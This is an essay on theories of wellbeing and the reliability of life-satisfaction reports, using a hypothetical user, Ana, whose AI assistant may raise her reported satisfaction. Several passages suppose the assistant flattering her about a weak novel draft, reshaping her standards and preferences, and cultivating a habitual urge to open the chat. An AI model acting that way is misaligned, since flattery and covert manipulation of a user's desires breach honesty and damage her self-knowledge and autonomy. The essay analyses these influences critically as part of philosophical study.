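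### Measuring feelings as they happen

The obvious remedy is to ask people how they feel at the time. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes the two main methods. In experience sampling, people's phones prompt them several times a day to record what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. Kahneman and colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in 2004 as a cheaper substitute. In this method, people divide a day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or walking the dog, and rate how they felt during each.

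Both methods rely less on memory. Lucas cites the psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore, who argue that people can report current feelings by introspection, but the further back they have to remember, the more they rely on general beliefs about how such situations usually feel. Ana might reason that evenings spent writing are the sort of thing she enjoys if she is asked about the whole spring, but she is more likely to notice that she is bored if she is asked at nine o'clock on a Tuesday.

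Random prompts would also show whether a rise came only from asking Ana just after a joke, since most of them would reach her when she felt as usual. This works only if the assistant cannot control when the prompts arrive.

These answers are still reports, as were the pain scores in the colonoscopy trial. Lucas warns that people may be unable to translate a feeling into a point on a scale, or unwilling to answer honestly. Courtesy can affect Ana's answers about her mood just as it can affect her answers about her life, and so can a change in how she uses the scale. Day reconstruction also relies on memory, so a good ending might improve her rating of a whole episode.

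Even an honest, consistent person may not know exactly how she feels. A review of Feldman's 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life* suggests that pleasure may often work by directing attention away from itself and toward other things. When Ana is absorbed in writing a chapter, the work may be pleasant partly because she isn't thinking about her feelings, and a phone prompt asking how she feels would interrupt the state it was meant to record. Background mood is also easy to miss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry observes that even theorists of pleasure tend to overlook it in favor of more striking episodes. If Ana has been slightly tense about money for a year, she may no longer think to report the tension, although it makes all her days a little worse.

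A constant error of this kind would not distort a comparison between January and June, since it would affect both answers equally. But the assistant could distort the comparison by changing the error. After months of replies describing her as calm, Ana might stop noticing her tension while remaining just as tense. She would report feeling better at every prompt, and a hedonist would have to say she was mistaken each time.

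Other people's impressions are a partial check on self-reports. Lucas cites an analysis of many studies in which people's ratings of their own wellbeing correlated at 0.42 on average with ratings by others who knew them, which is too high for the self-ratings to be just noise. But Ana's friends learn how she is partly from what she tells them, so if she is wrong about her feelings, they may be too.

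### The experience machine and Ana's novel

If the objection from Nozick's experience machine is right, even a perfect measure of feelings would not be a measure of wellbeing. A woman connected to the machine could have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while doing neither. She would believe it was all real, and her life could be more pleasant than any she would have had outside. Critics of hedonism think she is missing something that matters to how well her life goes, and conclude that wellbeing can't consist only in how life feels.

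According to the review of his 2004 book, Feldman replies that critics go wrong by looking at such a life from the outside when they should imagine living it. If it troubled the woman in the machine that her friends were unreal, that would be unpleasant, and a hedonist would already have counted it. If it never troubles her, nothing makes her life worse from her point of view.

The reply explains some of the pity people feel for her, since they know something she doesn't. It is unlikely to convince anyone who thinks a life can go badly in ways the person never discovers, because the two sides disagree about exactly that. Some people also reject the machine without taking an observer's position. Someone deciding whether to connect herself to it is thinking about her own future, and may still want to write a real book.

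Ana's pleasure in her weak draft, which she wrongly believes is nearly ready for publishers, is a small version of the problem. Another woman could have the same feelings and a draft that really is nearly ready. By Bramble's definition, the two would be equally well off. The same is true on Feldman's version, where Ana is as pleased as the better writer because, as Heathwood points out, being pleased that something is so requires only believing it.

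A hedonist could try to avoid this result by giving less weight to pleasures that rest on false beliefs. Feldman develops such a theory but sees no need for it. The reviewer objects that theorists who adjust the value of pleasures by outside standards give up the idea that made hedonism attractive, which is that a life is better for a person just insofar as it contains more pleasure or less pain. Feldman also does not discount the happiness of a housewife whose upbringing taught her to accept demeaning conditions, so he presumably would not discount Ana's contentment because of its origins.

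Hedonists can still condemn the flattery for what it leads to. If Ana sends the draft to a dozen publishers and they all reject it, the disappointment may outweigh the pleasant evenings, and she will have lost months in which honest criticism might have helped her write something better. But if she never sends it and never finds out, nothing offsets the pleasure. For a hedonist, then, the flattery was not a report-only influence, and a developer who penalized only that kind of influence would have no reason to discourage it.

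## Desire theories and objective lists: wellbeing depends on what actually happens

A hedonist thinks the flattery about Ana's novel has done her good if she never finds out that the draft is weak. A desire theorist can disagree, because Ana wanted to write a good novel and hasn't. Haybron distinguishes life satisfaction, which is an attitude, from preference satisfaction, which is a state of the world. Roughly, a person is satisfied with her life when she thinks she is getting what she wants, but her preferences are satisfied only when she is actually getting it.

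On a standard desire theory, then, the flattering replies raised Ana's report without bringing her closer to what she wanted. Hooker gives another example in *The Elements of Well-Being*. An amateur sleuth spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing she has solved it. She could have sincerely reported high satisfaction until she died. She had all the pleasure that success would have given her, so a hedonist thinks the failure itself did not make her worse off. A desire theorist thinks it did, because she did not get what she cared about most.

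Reports can also be too low. Suppose Ana's draft is good, and a publisher has decided to accept it but hasn't told her yet. She already has something she badly wanted, but she still answers 5.

Ana presumably also wants pleasant evenings, so the flattery may have satisfied that desire. A desire theorist would count those evenings as a benefit, weighted by how much they matter to her. If she cares far more about writing a good book, most of the rise in her reported life satisfaction does not reflect a rise in her wellbeing.

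### Getting it, knowing it and believing it

Desire theorists disagree about how a person's beliefs affect the benefit. Raibley lists three positions. Some think it is enough that the desired thing is true, some that the person must also know it is true, and some that she only has to believe it. They give different answers about Ana's wish for a good draft:

| Ana's situation | Being true is enough | She must know it | Believing it is enough |
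|---|---|---|---|
| Weak draft that she thinks is good | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
| Good draft that she thinks is weak | Benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Good draft that she knows is good | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |

Philosophers call the view in the last column subjective desire satisfaction, and Raibley names Heathwood as a defender of it. In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood argues for a matching view of happiness, on which being happy that something is so means wanting it to be so and believing that it is. The more strongly a person wants it, the happier she is about it. He argues that actually getting what one wants can't be what makes people happy, because nobody becomes happier without some change in their experience. For example, a man named Clay wants a well-attended funeral but doubts he will have one. Many mourners come, but Clay is dead and gets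 no happiness from it.

If wellbeing works the same way, the flattery benefited Ana, and a desire theorist would agree with a hedonist about her. But Heathwood's argument relies on happiness being something people experience, and the debate over the experience machine is about whether wellbeing must be something they experience too. A desire theorist who requires only belief also gives up what Hooker considers the main argument for preferring desire theories to hedonism, that people often care more about knowing the truth than about being blissfully ignorant.

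### The Addiction case

Many desire theorists measure a benefit by how strongly the person wants it. Raibley objects that the strength of a desire at a given moment is a poor guide to its importance. A man in a restaurant may want ketchup more intensely than he usually wants to achieve his long-term goals, but it is hard to believe that getting it does him correspondingly more good.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more serious version of the problem in 1984, in a case he called Addiction. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit will give you all the supplies you need.

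If wellbeing is the sum of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, minus the frustrated ones, then accepting the offer would make your life better. You would also want not to be an addict, but Parfit, quoted by Raibley, replies that this desire and your later regrets would probably be weaker than the cravings. If each morning's satisfied craving had a strength of 9 and each day's regret a strength of 4, the drug would add 5 to your wellbeing every day, yet few people would want it on those terms.

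Ana's assistant could benefit her in the same dubious way. It could give her a strong urge to open the chat every evening, which she can always satisfy. If wellbeing is the sum of her satisfied desires, the assistant makes her better off by creating that urge and then satisfying it.

Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which are about a person's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The wish not to live as an addict is global, so it counts even when it is faint, while the craving for today's injection is local and doesn't count. The life-satisfaction question suits this theory better than a theory that adds up every desire, because Ana is meant to answer it by setting aside tonight's urge and considering her life as a whole. If she wishes she didn't have the urge, she might give a lower rating even though she satisfies the urge every evening.

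### Is life satisfaction theory a global desire theory?

Plant thinks life satisfaction theory is the global desire theory under another name. He asks how anyone could judge their life except by comparing how it is going with how they want it to go. Both theories also make people the authorities on their own lives. He doesn't claim to have proved that there is no difference, and he invites anyone who sees one to say what it is.

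Desire theories and life-satisfaction theories both come in versions that depend only on the person's state of mind and versions that also depend on the facts, so Haybron's contrast between an attitude and a state of the world doesn't always separate them. Plant replies to Haybron that some desire theorists, such as Heathwood, require only that a person believe she has what she wants. Sumner, a life-satisfaction theorist, won't count a person's satisfaction with her life if it depends on her not knowing about her partner's affairs.

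This reply means that we should compare matching versions of life satisfaction and global desire theories. The basic life satisfaction theory implies that Ana gains from being wrong about her novel, while a global desire theory that requires the desire to come true does not. The basic theory is much closer to a global desire theory that requires only that she believe her desire has come true.

Even that version seems to differ from it in two ways. First, people can judge their lives by standards that don't match what they want. Plant's example of the gay man from a religious family may be a case of this, because the man could want exactly the life he has and still judge it to be going badly by a rule he wishes he didn't accept. Second, people can be satisfied with less than they want. Ana might be content as an employee and still, if offered the choice, prefer a life in which she ran her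 own firm. Plant could say that she would then be less than completely satisfied, and that her 7 measures how far her life falls short of the one she prefers. But that assumes the question measures how well her life is going, which Haybron denies.

Plant is right that the two theories share a weakness. If Ana's wellbeing depends on her desires about her life, someone can change it by changing those desires, so his objection about whimsicality also applies to the global desire theory.

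### When the desires change and the life doesn't

Suppose that by June Ana wants only what she has. She has lost her frustrated desire to run a firm and gained a satisfied desire for the quiet life as an employee that she was already leading, which she now wants for its own sake.

Whether losing a frustrated desire is a benefit can depend on what the desire was like. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, distinguishes between favoring something and disfavoring its absence. For example, he has a negative attitude toward having a headache but feels neutral about not having one. He also argues that missing something good is not in itself bad. If it bothered Ana in January to be working for someone else, losing her ambition has removed something bad from her life. If she only thought that having a firm would be nice, she was missing a possible good, and she is no better off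 now that she has stopped wanting it.

The headache example also gives a reason to be careful about new desires. Nearly everyone prefers not having a headache to having one. Bykvist points out that if satisfying that preference were a positive benefit, people could improve their lives by creating and satisfying more preferences of this kind. Raibley draws a similar lesson from Addiction. He agrees that choosing realistic goals is important, but denies that creating and fulfilling random desires is good for people, because a person's desires don't always reflect what she cares about.

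A rule that no new desires count would exclude too much, however. Heathwood imagines a father whose son announces that he has made the baseball team. The father didn't know his son had tried out, so he had never wanted him to make the team, but he wants it now and is delighted. People also come to love music, cities and other people they once had no interest in. If satisfying a new desire did them no good, a teacher could hardly benefit a student by giving her a new interest. Ana may likewise have come to care deeply about having a quiet life, so her new desire need not be random.

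How long Ana has had a desire may matter too. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories give the wrong value to fleeting desires, long-standing ones and changes in a desire's strength. If Ana wanted her own firm for fifteen years and has been happy without one for three months, it seems wrong to consider only what she wants in June. Yet giving the fifteen years much weight could imply that she is worse off for outgrowing her ambition.

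Bykvist approaches the problem by comparing whole lives instead of stages of one life. He imagines a philosopher choosing between a post at Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. The philosopher will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Another person knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. If the better life is the one a person prefers, it is unclear which of their possible preferences should count.

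He shows that two plausible principles about such cases contradict each other. The table uses his numbers but applies them to two whole lives that Ana might lead. A positive number means she favors a life, a negative number means she disfavors it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | Attitude to the ambitious life | Attitude to the contented life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the ambitious life | 0 | −2 |
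| If she leads the contented life | 8 | 6 |

It seems plausible that a life is good for Ana if, and only if, she would favor it while leading it. Then the contented life is good for her and the ambitious life is not, so the ambitious life can't be better for her. It also seems plausible that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. She would prefer the ambitious life either way, by 0 to −2 if she led the ambitious life and by 8 to 6 if she led the contented one. Together, the two principles imply that the ambitious life both is and isn't better for her.

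Bykvist rejects the principle about preferring one life whichever she led. He thinks the only feelings that matter are those Ana would have about each life while leading it. These are 0 for the ambitious life and 6 for the contented life, so on his view the contented life is better.

Among several other solutions, he considers using the preferences Ana would have if she were fully informed, including about how her own attitudes would change. This works for someone who wants to be married only if she will go on wanting it. But people's ideals aren't usually conditional in this way. You may want to be honest in ten years even if by then you have stopped caring about honesty, and Ana may feel the same way about her ambition.

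Another solution is to rely on Ana's actual preferences, but then which life is better for her could depend on which one she chooses. Bykvist also rejects considering only which life she prefers, and not how much she likes each. Suppose she would be indifferent between the two lives whichever she led, but would hate both while leading one and love both while leading the other. If only her preference between them mattered, the two lives would be equally good for her, which he finds absurd.

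If Bykvist is right, making someone love a life that she would otherwise have felt indifferent about can benefit her. This doesn't settle whether Ana gained between January and June, because he assumes that each attitude keeps the same strength throughout a life and already meets any conditions a desire theorist sets, such as being rational and autonomous. He also says that his solution doesn't cover conflicts between a person's desires at different times, or the creation and satisfaction of new desires. But his argument does count against the objection that Ana's contented life is worse for her because she would have disliked the idea of it while leading an ambitious one.

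### Keeping preferences and discarding aspirations

Satisfaction can also fail to match a person's preferences when those preferences stay the same. In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008) compare two people. One is a typical Icelander with a degree, who earns $36,510 a year and can expect to live to 81.5. The other is a typical Sierra Leonean who never went to school, earns $806 a year and can expect to live to 41.8. Suppose both are used to their circumstances and equally satisfied. Both may still strongly prefer the Icelander's life. The three economists argue that calling the two equally well off would contradict a judgment the two people share.

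In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on her life, how she ranks possible lives, and her aspirations, which include her expectations and the people she compares herself with. Her answer to a survey also depends on disturbances, such as her mood or a feeling that she ought to sound cheerful. The economists think that only her life and her ranking should affect how well off we take her to be.

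Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, turn this into a principle. If two people rank lives in the same way, the one whose life ranks higher is better off, whatever their satisfaction scores. The principle also applies to one person at different times. To show that this matters in practice, they cite studies of people who have lost a limb, some of whom return to a good satisfaction score but still strongly prefer not to be disabled.

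Researchers can use satisfaction surveys to estimate the ranking. If good health raises people's answers by as much as an extra $2,000 a month does, that suggests how much income they would give up for good health. The economists treat anything that raises or lowers the answers without changing such trade-offs as a difference in aspirations, and leave it out. They then calculate each person's equivalent income, which is the income at which she would consider a life in good health, with everything else at a chosen reference level, just as good as the life she has.

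For a simple illustration, suppose that surveys yield this formula for people with Ana's priorities:

report = a + y + 2h

Here y is monthly income in thousands of dollars, and h is 1 for a healthy back and 0 for a bad one. The number a represents aspirations and is higher when a person expects less. A healthy back adds as much to the report as $2,000 a month, so someone with a bad back has an equivalent income $2,000 below her actual income.

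| | y | h | a | Report | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | $1,000 |
| June, with lower aspirations | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | $1,000 |
| June, with a cured back | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | $3,000 |
| June, taking the cured back for granted | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | $3,000 |

Ana's answer rises from 5 to 7 whether she comes to expect less or her back is cured, but only the cure raises her equivalent income. The cure still counts as an improvement after she gets used to it and answers 5 again.

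Fleurbaey and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 5,340 Russians in 2000. They took spending, health, housing and employment as the relevant parts of a person's life. Health made more difference to the satisfaction of older and more educated people. Unemployment greatly lowered the satisfaction of the highly educated but had no clear effect on that of others. The economists kept these differences because they thought the differences reflected what people cared about.

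The least satisfied fifth of people spent about 60% more, on average, than the fifth with the lowest equivalent incomes, and rated their health higher. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, which uses Russian data from 1995 to 2003, also finds that the two measures identify different groups as worst off.

The method discards changes in aspirations, courtesy and scale use alike, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them. But it may also discard real benefits. Fleurbaey and colleagues left marriage off their list of relevant parts of life because they assumed that inequalities in private matters don't justify redistribution. That may be a good reason when designing a tax system, but it doesn't show that marriage has no effect on wellbeing. If Ana's report rose because she had made a close friend, and friendship wasn't on the list, the method would discard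 the rise as if only her aspirations had changed.

The method also assumes that, if their aspirations stay fixed, people report higher satisfaction with lives they rank higher. Decancq and colleagues say this is hard to test, because it is almost impossible to keep a person's aspirations fixed when her life changes.

Changing Ana's ranking itself would change her equivalent income. Suppose her conversations lead her to care half as much about her back, so that a healthy one is worth only $1,000 a month to her. Her equivalent income then rises from $1,000 to $2,000, although her back is no better. The economists accept results of this kind. In one of their examples, Bob has a lower income and worse health than Ann, but he is better off because he cares less about health. That may be reasonable for two people with different outlooks, but it is harder to accept if an assistant has given Ann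 Bob's preferences. The economists say they want to respect well-informed and well-considered preferences, so they could refuse to count the change in Ana's preferences if she had made it without thinking or because of false information.

### Goods that don't depend on what Ana thinks of them

Objective-list theorists don't have to decide which of Ana's changing desires count, because they think some things are good for her whether she wants them or not. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. To test whether something belongs on the list, he imagines two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of that thing. If the life with more of it seems better for the person living it, he asks whether one of the other goods could explain why.

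Lowering Ana's standards doesn't give her any more friends or achievements. On a theory like Hooker's, her report could therefore rise by two points while most of what is good in her life stayed the same. She would still gain if being more contented were pleasant, since pleasure is on the list. She might also gain important knowledge about her own life if the conversations about gratitude made her notice how loyal her friends had been.

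The flattery about Ana's novel could make her worse off. It gives her some pleasure but no achievement, and it leaves her with a false belief about her abilities. Hooker thinks that self-knowledge is especially valuable and that knowing one's own failings is more important than knowing other people's. If the loss of self-knowledge outweighs the pleasure, Ana's report rises while her wellbeing falls. A developer who penalized only influences that change the report without changing wellbeing would miss this more harmful kind.

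Ana could also lose autonomy, which Hooker counts as a good in itself. In his example, Jill would lack autonomy if Jack controlled her choices by controlling her value judgments. An assistant that controlled Ana's standards would likewise deprive her of autonomy, even if she enjoyed the result.

Ana's attitudes matter more on some hybrid theories. A pluralist theory has more than one kind of good, while a hybrid theory typically has more than one condition that a thing must meet to be good for someone (Fanciullo 2020, *Reviving Hedonism*). On Joseph Raz's hybrid view, wellbeing consists in the successful and whole-hearted pursuit of worthwhile goals. Ana wouldn't benefit from succeeding at something worthless, however proud she was of it. She must also pursue worthwhile goals in the right spirit. Raz doesn't require her to reflect on a goal and approve of it, but he thinks that resentment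 or self-hatred can prevent her from benefiting.

Suppose Ana has spent years looking after her father and resents it. If conversations with the assistant end her resentment, then on Raz's view caring for him starts to benefit her, although she does no more for him than before. Changing her attitude alone could then greatly improve her wellbeing.

Hooker thinks a good relationship can benefit someone even while she resents it. He describes a woman who resents a relationship for years before realizing it was one of the most significant things in her life. She may conclude that she had been better off than she thought. If she is right, the relationship was already good for her when she resented it, and would have been even if she had never changed her mind. But the example is persuasive partly because she does change her mind, and it is harder to believe that the relationship was good for her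 if she resented it until she died.

### Contented people who have very little

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring wellbeing by what people feel or want. As Decancq and colleagues report, Sen wrote in 1985 that someone who is underfed, homeless and ill may still count as happy, or as having their desires fulfilled, if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". He called this physical-condition neglect. It affects desire theories as well as hedonism, because a person who wants only what she can get may have nearly everything she wants.

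An objective-list theorist can say that such a person is badly off because she lacks things that would be good for her whether or not she misses them. Food and shelter aren't on Hooker's list, and he would presumably regard them as means to other goods, as he does medicine and sleep. But a woman who spends all day finding enough to eat has few important options and little chance to learn or achieve much.

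Critics find this paternalistic. The economist Richard Layard, who wants governments to promote happiness, writes that if we set aside people's own feelings about their lives, "we play God and decide what is good for others". Thoma (2020) describes a related ideal of "anti-paternalist" measurement, under which economists shouldn't impose their own or a third party's idea of what is good for a person.

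One reply is that judging someone to be badly off doesn't give anyone permission to interfere with her. A list theorist can believe that a contented woman is badly off and also that nobody should force her to change, especially if autonomy is one of the goods on the list.

Fleurbaey and colleagues instead reply that relying on satisfaction scores can itself override people's judgments. Suppose the contented woman says she would rather have enough to eat and a house. She has adapted her aspirations but still ranks that life above her own, so someone who calls her badly off agrees with her about which life is better. The charge of paternalism has more force if she understands what she is turning down, is free to accept it, and still sincerely prefers to live as she does, because a list theorist who says she is mistaken is then overruling her.

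A list theorist might say that some people who choose to live with very little, such as monks, may have a great deal of friendship, knowledge and achievement, so their lives could go well according to the list. But how well they go depends on how much each good counts, and Fleurbaey and colleagues note that any weights that don't reflect people's own views again invite the charge of paternalism. If Ana thinks her new peace of mind is worth more than the firm she might have founded, a list theorist who disagrees has to explain why her weighting is wrong.

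## Whether a judgment exists before the question is asked

Life satisfaction theorists hold that wellbeing consists in a person's judgment of her life. Unlike hedonists and objective-list theorists, they can't say how well Ana's life was going in January without knowing whether she had an opinion about it. She may not have had one, because people spend most of their time thinking about other things.

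Whether the judgment already exists also affects what it means for a report to be wrong. If Ana privately puts her life at 5 and types 7 to please her assistant, she misstates a judgment she already has. But if she first formed a view of her life as a whole when the question appeared in the chat window, she had no earlier judgment to misstate, and whatever influenced her answer may have influenced the judgment itself.

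People can hold a judgment without having it in mind. A man who thinks his sister is generous still thinks so while he is asleep. Philosophers call this a standing attitude, and they distinguish it from a readiness to form an attitude when the question comes up. For example, you have probably never considered whether a giraffe could stand upright in your kitchen. You could answer immediately, but you had no opinion about it until now. Ana may have already held a judgment about her life before she was asked, or she may have formed it in response to the question.

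### Timmy and the philosopher

In *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness?*, Feldman (2019) sums up a dilemma he first posed to life satisfaction theorists in 2008. They must require either that a person actually judges her life to be going well, or only that she would if she considered the question. He directs it at theories of happiness, but it applies equally to a theory on which wellbeing consists in a favorable judgment.

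Requiring an actual judgment excludes too many people. Someone absorbed in raising children or building boats may never stop to assess her life, and may seem as happy as anyone who does. Suikkanen (2011), in *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, mentions the option of accepting this exclusion. Unreflective people would then lack one kind of happiness, but they could still have plenty of pleasure and high wellbeing. That option is much less attractive to someone who thinks the judgment is wellbeing, because she would have to say that unreflective people have no wellbeing.

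Standing judgments solve part of the problem. Ana formed a view of her life in January and kept it while she was busy with other things, so the theory can still assign her a level of wellbeing when she isn't thinking about her life. But a standing judgment can go out of date. If her new job keeps her too busy to reconsider her life until June, her judgment stays at 5 all spring, and the theory implies that her wellbeing does too. And someone who has never assessed her life has no standing judgment.

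The theorist could instead ask how a person would judge their life if they considered it. Feldman's character Timmy is cheerful and fond of parties, and he never wonders whether his life is worthwhile. If he did, he would be dismayed and conclude that he had wasted it. A theory that relies on the judgment he would make therefore counts him as unhappy. Feldman also imagines a philosopher absorbed in her work. If someone interrupted her and made her assess her life, she would be annoyed and rate it poorly, partly because she was no longer doing philosophy. Suikkanen adds racing drivers and fighter pilots, who might crash if they stopped to reflect.

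Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. The theorist wants to evaluate an unreflective life, but does so by imagining that the person reflects, which changes the life. A survey actually causes this change, because asking Timmy how satisfied he is with his life makes him reflect on it for a moment. He might honestly answer 2, but that answer would still be a poor guide to how he was doing a minute earlier.

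A simpler problem with hypothetical judgments is that nobody has made them. Timmy does not judge his life worthless, and may never do so. It is hard to see how his wellbeing could consist in a judgment he never makes, especially if Sumner is right that a benefit must affect a person's experience.

### Letting an idealized self do the judging

Suikkanen tries to defend the theory with an idea from the philosopher Michael Smith. Suppose a squash player has just lost and is so angry that she would hit her opponent if she tried to shake hands. A fully rational version of her would stay calm and shake hands, but it doesn't follow that the angry player should try. Smith's solution is to ask what the rational version would want the actual player to do, given how angry she is. The rational version would want her to stay away from her opponent.

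Suikkanen applies this to happiness using an idealized version of Ana, Ana+, who knows what Ana wants, likes and values, and what has happened in her life. Ana+ draws up the best life plan for Ana and compares it with Ana's actual life. Ana is happy to degree *n* if and only if Ana+ would judge that Ana's life matches the plan to degree *n*. Ana herself doesn't have to judge anything, and nobody interrupts her. On this account, Timmy counts as happy because his idealized self knows that reflection would only depress him, and so plans a life for him with a lot of parties and no reflection.

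Under this proposal, most of the ways Ana's assistant could have raised her answer would be report-only influences. Ana+ knows that the novel is weak, so flattery doesn't affect her verdict. Ana's good mood and politeness don't affect it either. The new job and the treated back still count if Ana cares about them.

Her lower standards are harder to classify because Suikkanen's framework has many possible versions. Ana+ might plan to satisfy as many of Ana's wants as possible, only the deepest ones, or only those Ana would still have if she were fully informed. Ana+ might also know which lives are objectively good and plan accordingly. In a later footnote, Suikkanen leaves open whether the idealized self should use only the person's current fundamental desires or include those she had before they changed. If Ana+ may consider only what Ana wants in June, an assistant that has talked Ana out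 of her ambition has also changed the plan against which Ana+ measures her life.

Feldman replies by asking whether the plan has to be possible for the person. Suppose it can include only what the person can still do. Smoky, a lifelong smoker, is dying in misery and bitterly regrets his habit. Every plan still open to him contains the same decades of smoking, so his life closely matches the best of them, and the theory implies that he is very happy. Including options he had earlier would avoid this result for Smoky, who could have quit, but not for Luckless, whose condition has made him miserable since birth.

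If the plan can include the impossible, Luckless's life falls well short of it, which is the right result. But Mr. Chipper's life then falls well short too, even though he is perfectly content and as healthy, wealthy and wise as a person can be. His idealized self could plan a life in which impossible pills made him wiser, and so judge his actual life a poor match.

Suikkanen (2019), in *The advice models of happiness*, answers that a life plan ranks a person's wants by how much they matter to him, rather than listing feasible actions. Smoky deeply wants to be healthy and Luckless to be free of pain, so their plans include these things even though neither man can have them. Mr. Chipper only "might like" to be healthier and wiser, so his plan can leave that out. Suikkanen would accept that Mr. Chipper was unhappy if he desperately wanted something he knew he couldn't have.

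This reply handles all three cases well, but it doesn't address Feldman's other complaint, that nothing in the theory requires anyone to be satisfied with a whole life. All that matters is how closely a life resembles a plan, and any well-informed planner with the right aims could draw up the plan. The result depends on the ranking of wants, and Ana+ is a way of calculating whether Ana has what she most wants. As a theory of wellbeing, this would be close to a global desire theory that requires the desires to come true. The view that Ana's own judgment is her wellbeing still requires her to have a judgment.

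### Mood and the weather

Whether people have such judgments is partly an empirical question, and the evidence that they don't comes mainly from experiments in which something trivial appears to change their answers. The best known are two that Schwarz and Clore reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then said how satisfied they were with their lives. In the second, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in better moods reported more satisfaction in both experiments, but the effect of a bad mood disappeared when participants had another explanation for the mood. For example, rain no longer lowered reported satisfaction if the interviewer first asked about the weather.

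Schwarz and Clore propose that people treat their mood as information. People ask themselves how they feel about their lives instead of reviewing them, and mistake gloom about the rain for gloom about their lives. Mentioning the rain corrects the mistake. If people usually answer this way, they either have no settled view of their lives or don't consult it.

The second experiment had about fourteen people in each of its six conditions, so its results could easily have been due to chance. Larger studies have mostly failed to find these effects. Robinson and Klein cite a large study by Lucas and Lawless (2013) in which most weather conditions didn't predict life satisfaction. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses another large replication, which followed the same people over time. Participants' answers varied no more than those in the original, and allowing for lasting differences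 between people removed half of the variation, so even a small effect should have been easier to find. The blog concludes that the data are overwhelmingly against an effect of current weather, but adds that the theory about mood could still be true, since rain may not put people in a bad enough mood.

Experiments that change mood more directly are a better test of the theory. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap and colleagues, 2017) reports nine of them, with larger samples than the original, and most found no clear effect. Robinson and Klein also describe a study by Eid and Diener (2004) in which momentary moods had only a small influence on people's answers over twelve weeks. So the joke that made Ana laugh just before the June question probably added much less than two points to her answer.

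### The Gallup experiment

Earlier questions can have a much larger effect than mood. Robinson and Klein describe an experiment in which people rated both their dating lives and their happiness in general. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.16 when the general question came first and 0.55 when the dating question did. When the dating question came first but the researchers made clear that they were asking two separate questions, the correlation was 0.26. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) later analyzed sixteen studies of question order and found very inconsistent results. They also tried to repeat some of the studies and found no significant effects.

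The strongest evidence that question order can matter comes from the polling company Gallup, which began telephoning 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day in January 2008. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America*, Deaton (2012) wanted to use their answers to track how the crisis had affected people's lives. The survey asked political questions, such as whether respondents approved of the president, right before Cantril's ladder. When the average ladder score moved suddenly as these questions changed, Gallup ran an experiment. From early January to early April 2009, it asked a randomly chosen half of respondents the political questions first and started the other half with the ladder.

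People who had just heard the political questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than those who had not. Unemployed people were about 0.8 of a rung below comparable full-time workers, so by Deaton's calculation, three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much. On the day of President Obama's inauguration, neither half of the sample heard any political questions, and the gap between the halves was 0.15 of a rung, which could easily be chance with about 500 people in each group.

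About sixteen questions later, those who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. But they were just as likely to report they had smiled, enjoyed themselves or felt happy the day before. They were slightly more likely to report some negative feelings, by 1.7 percentage points for stress and 0.6 for anger. The questions about feelings came even later in the interview, so some of the effect may have worn off by then.

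In April 2009, Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap in ladder scores between people who were asked the political questions and people who weren't fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. In August, Gallup cut the political questions to one, and the gap disappeared. In the published averages, the April change looked like a sudden rise in national wellbeing during a recession. Deaton notes that income per person would ordinarily have had to more than double to produce a rise that large.

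Deaton and Stone (2016) found in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* that people who were first asked about the direction of the country rated their own lives lower only if they disapproved of it. This pattern seems to reflect their opinion of the country carrying over to their opinion of their lives, and not just annoyance at having to answer a pollster's questions.

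These people may have had no view of their lives and made one up out of whatever was on their minds, or they may have had a view and failed to consult it. Someone who has just complained about Congress may hear a question about the best and worst possible life as another question about the state of things. The ladder may encourage this, since Nilsson and colleagues found that it makes people think of power. One question about their personal lives brought most respondents back to their usual answers, which is easier to explain if they already had a view of their lives. But the extra question may only have given them better material for making up a judgment.

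For a life satisfaction theorist, whether Gallup's political questions lowered respondents' wellbeing depends on which explanation is right. If respondents had a standing judgment and the questions distracted them from it, only their reports fell. If they made their only judgment during the call, then on the basic theory they were worse off by about half a rung, at least until the call ended. A hedonist would say the questions did almost no harm either way, apart from a little stress.

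### Two answers in one interview

If people have standing judgments, they should give similar answers when asked twice. In *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, Lucas, Freedman and Cornman used an interview in which people reported their life satisfaction at the beginning and again about an hour later. Lucas reports that the two answers correlated at only 0.62. Since a person's life rarely changes much in an hour, this seems to be evidence against standing judgments.

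But the researchers also had the same people's answers from earlier years. The first and last answers in the interview were equally related to those earlier answers, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.50. If the questions in between had led people to form a new judgment, the last answer should have correlated less with the earlier ones than the first did. The content of the interview had only a small effect on the final answer. Each answer seems to have combined something fairly stable with a good deal of random variation, and the hour of questions does not seem to have changed the stable part.

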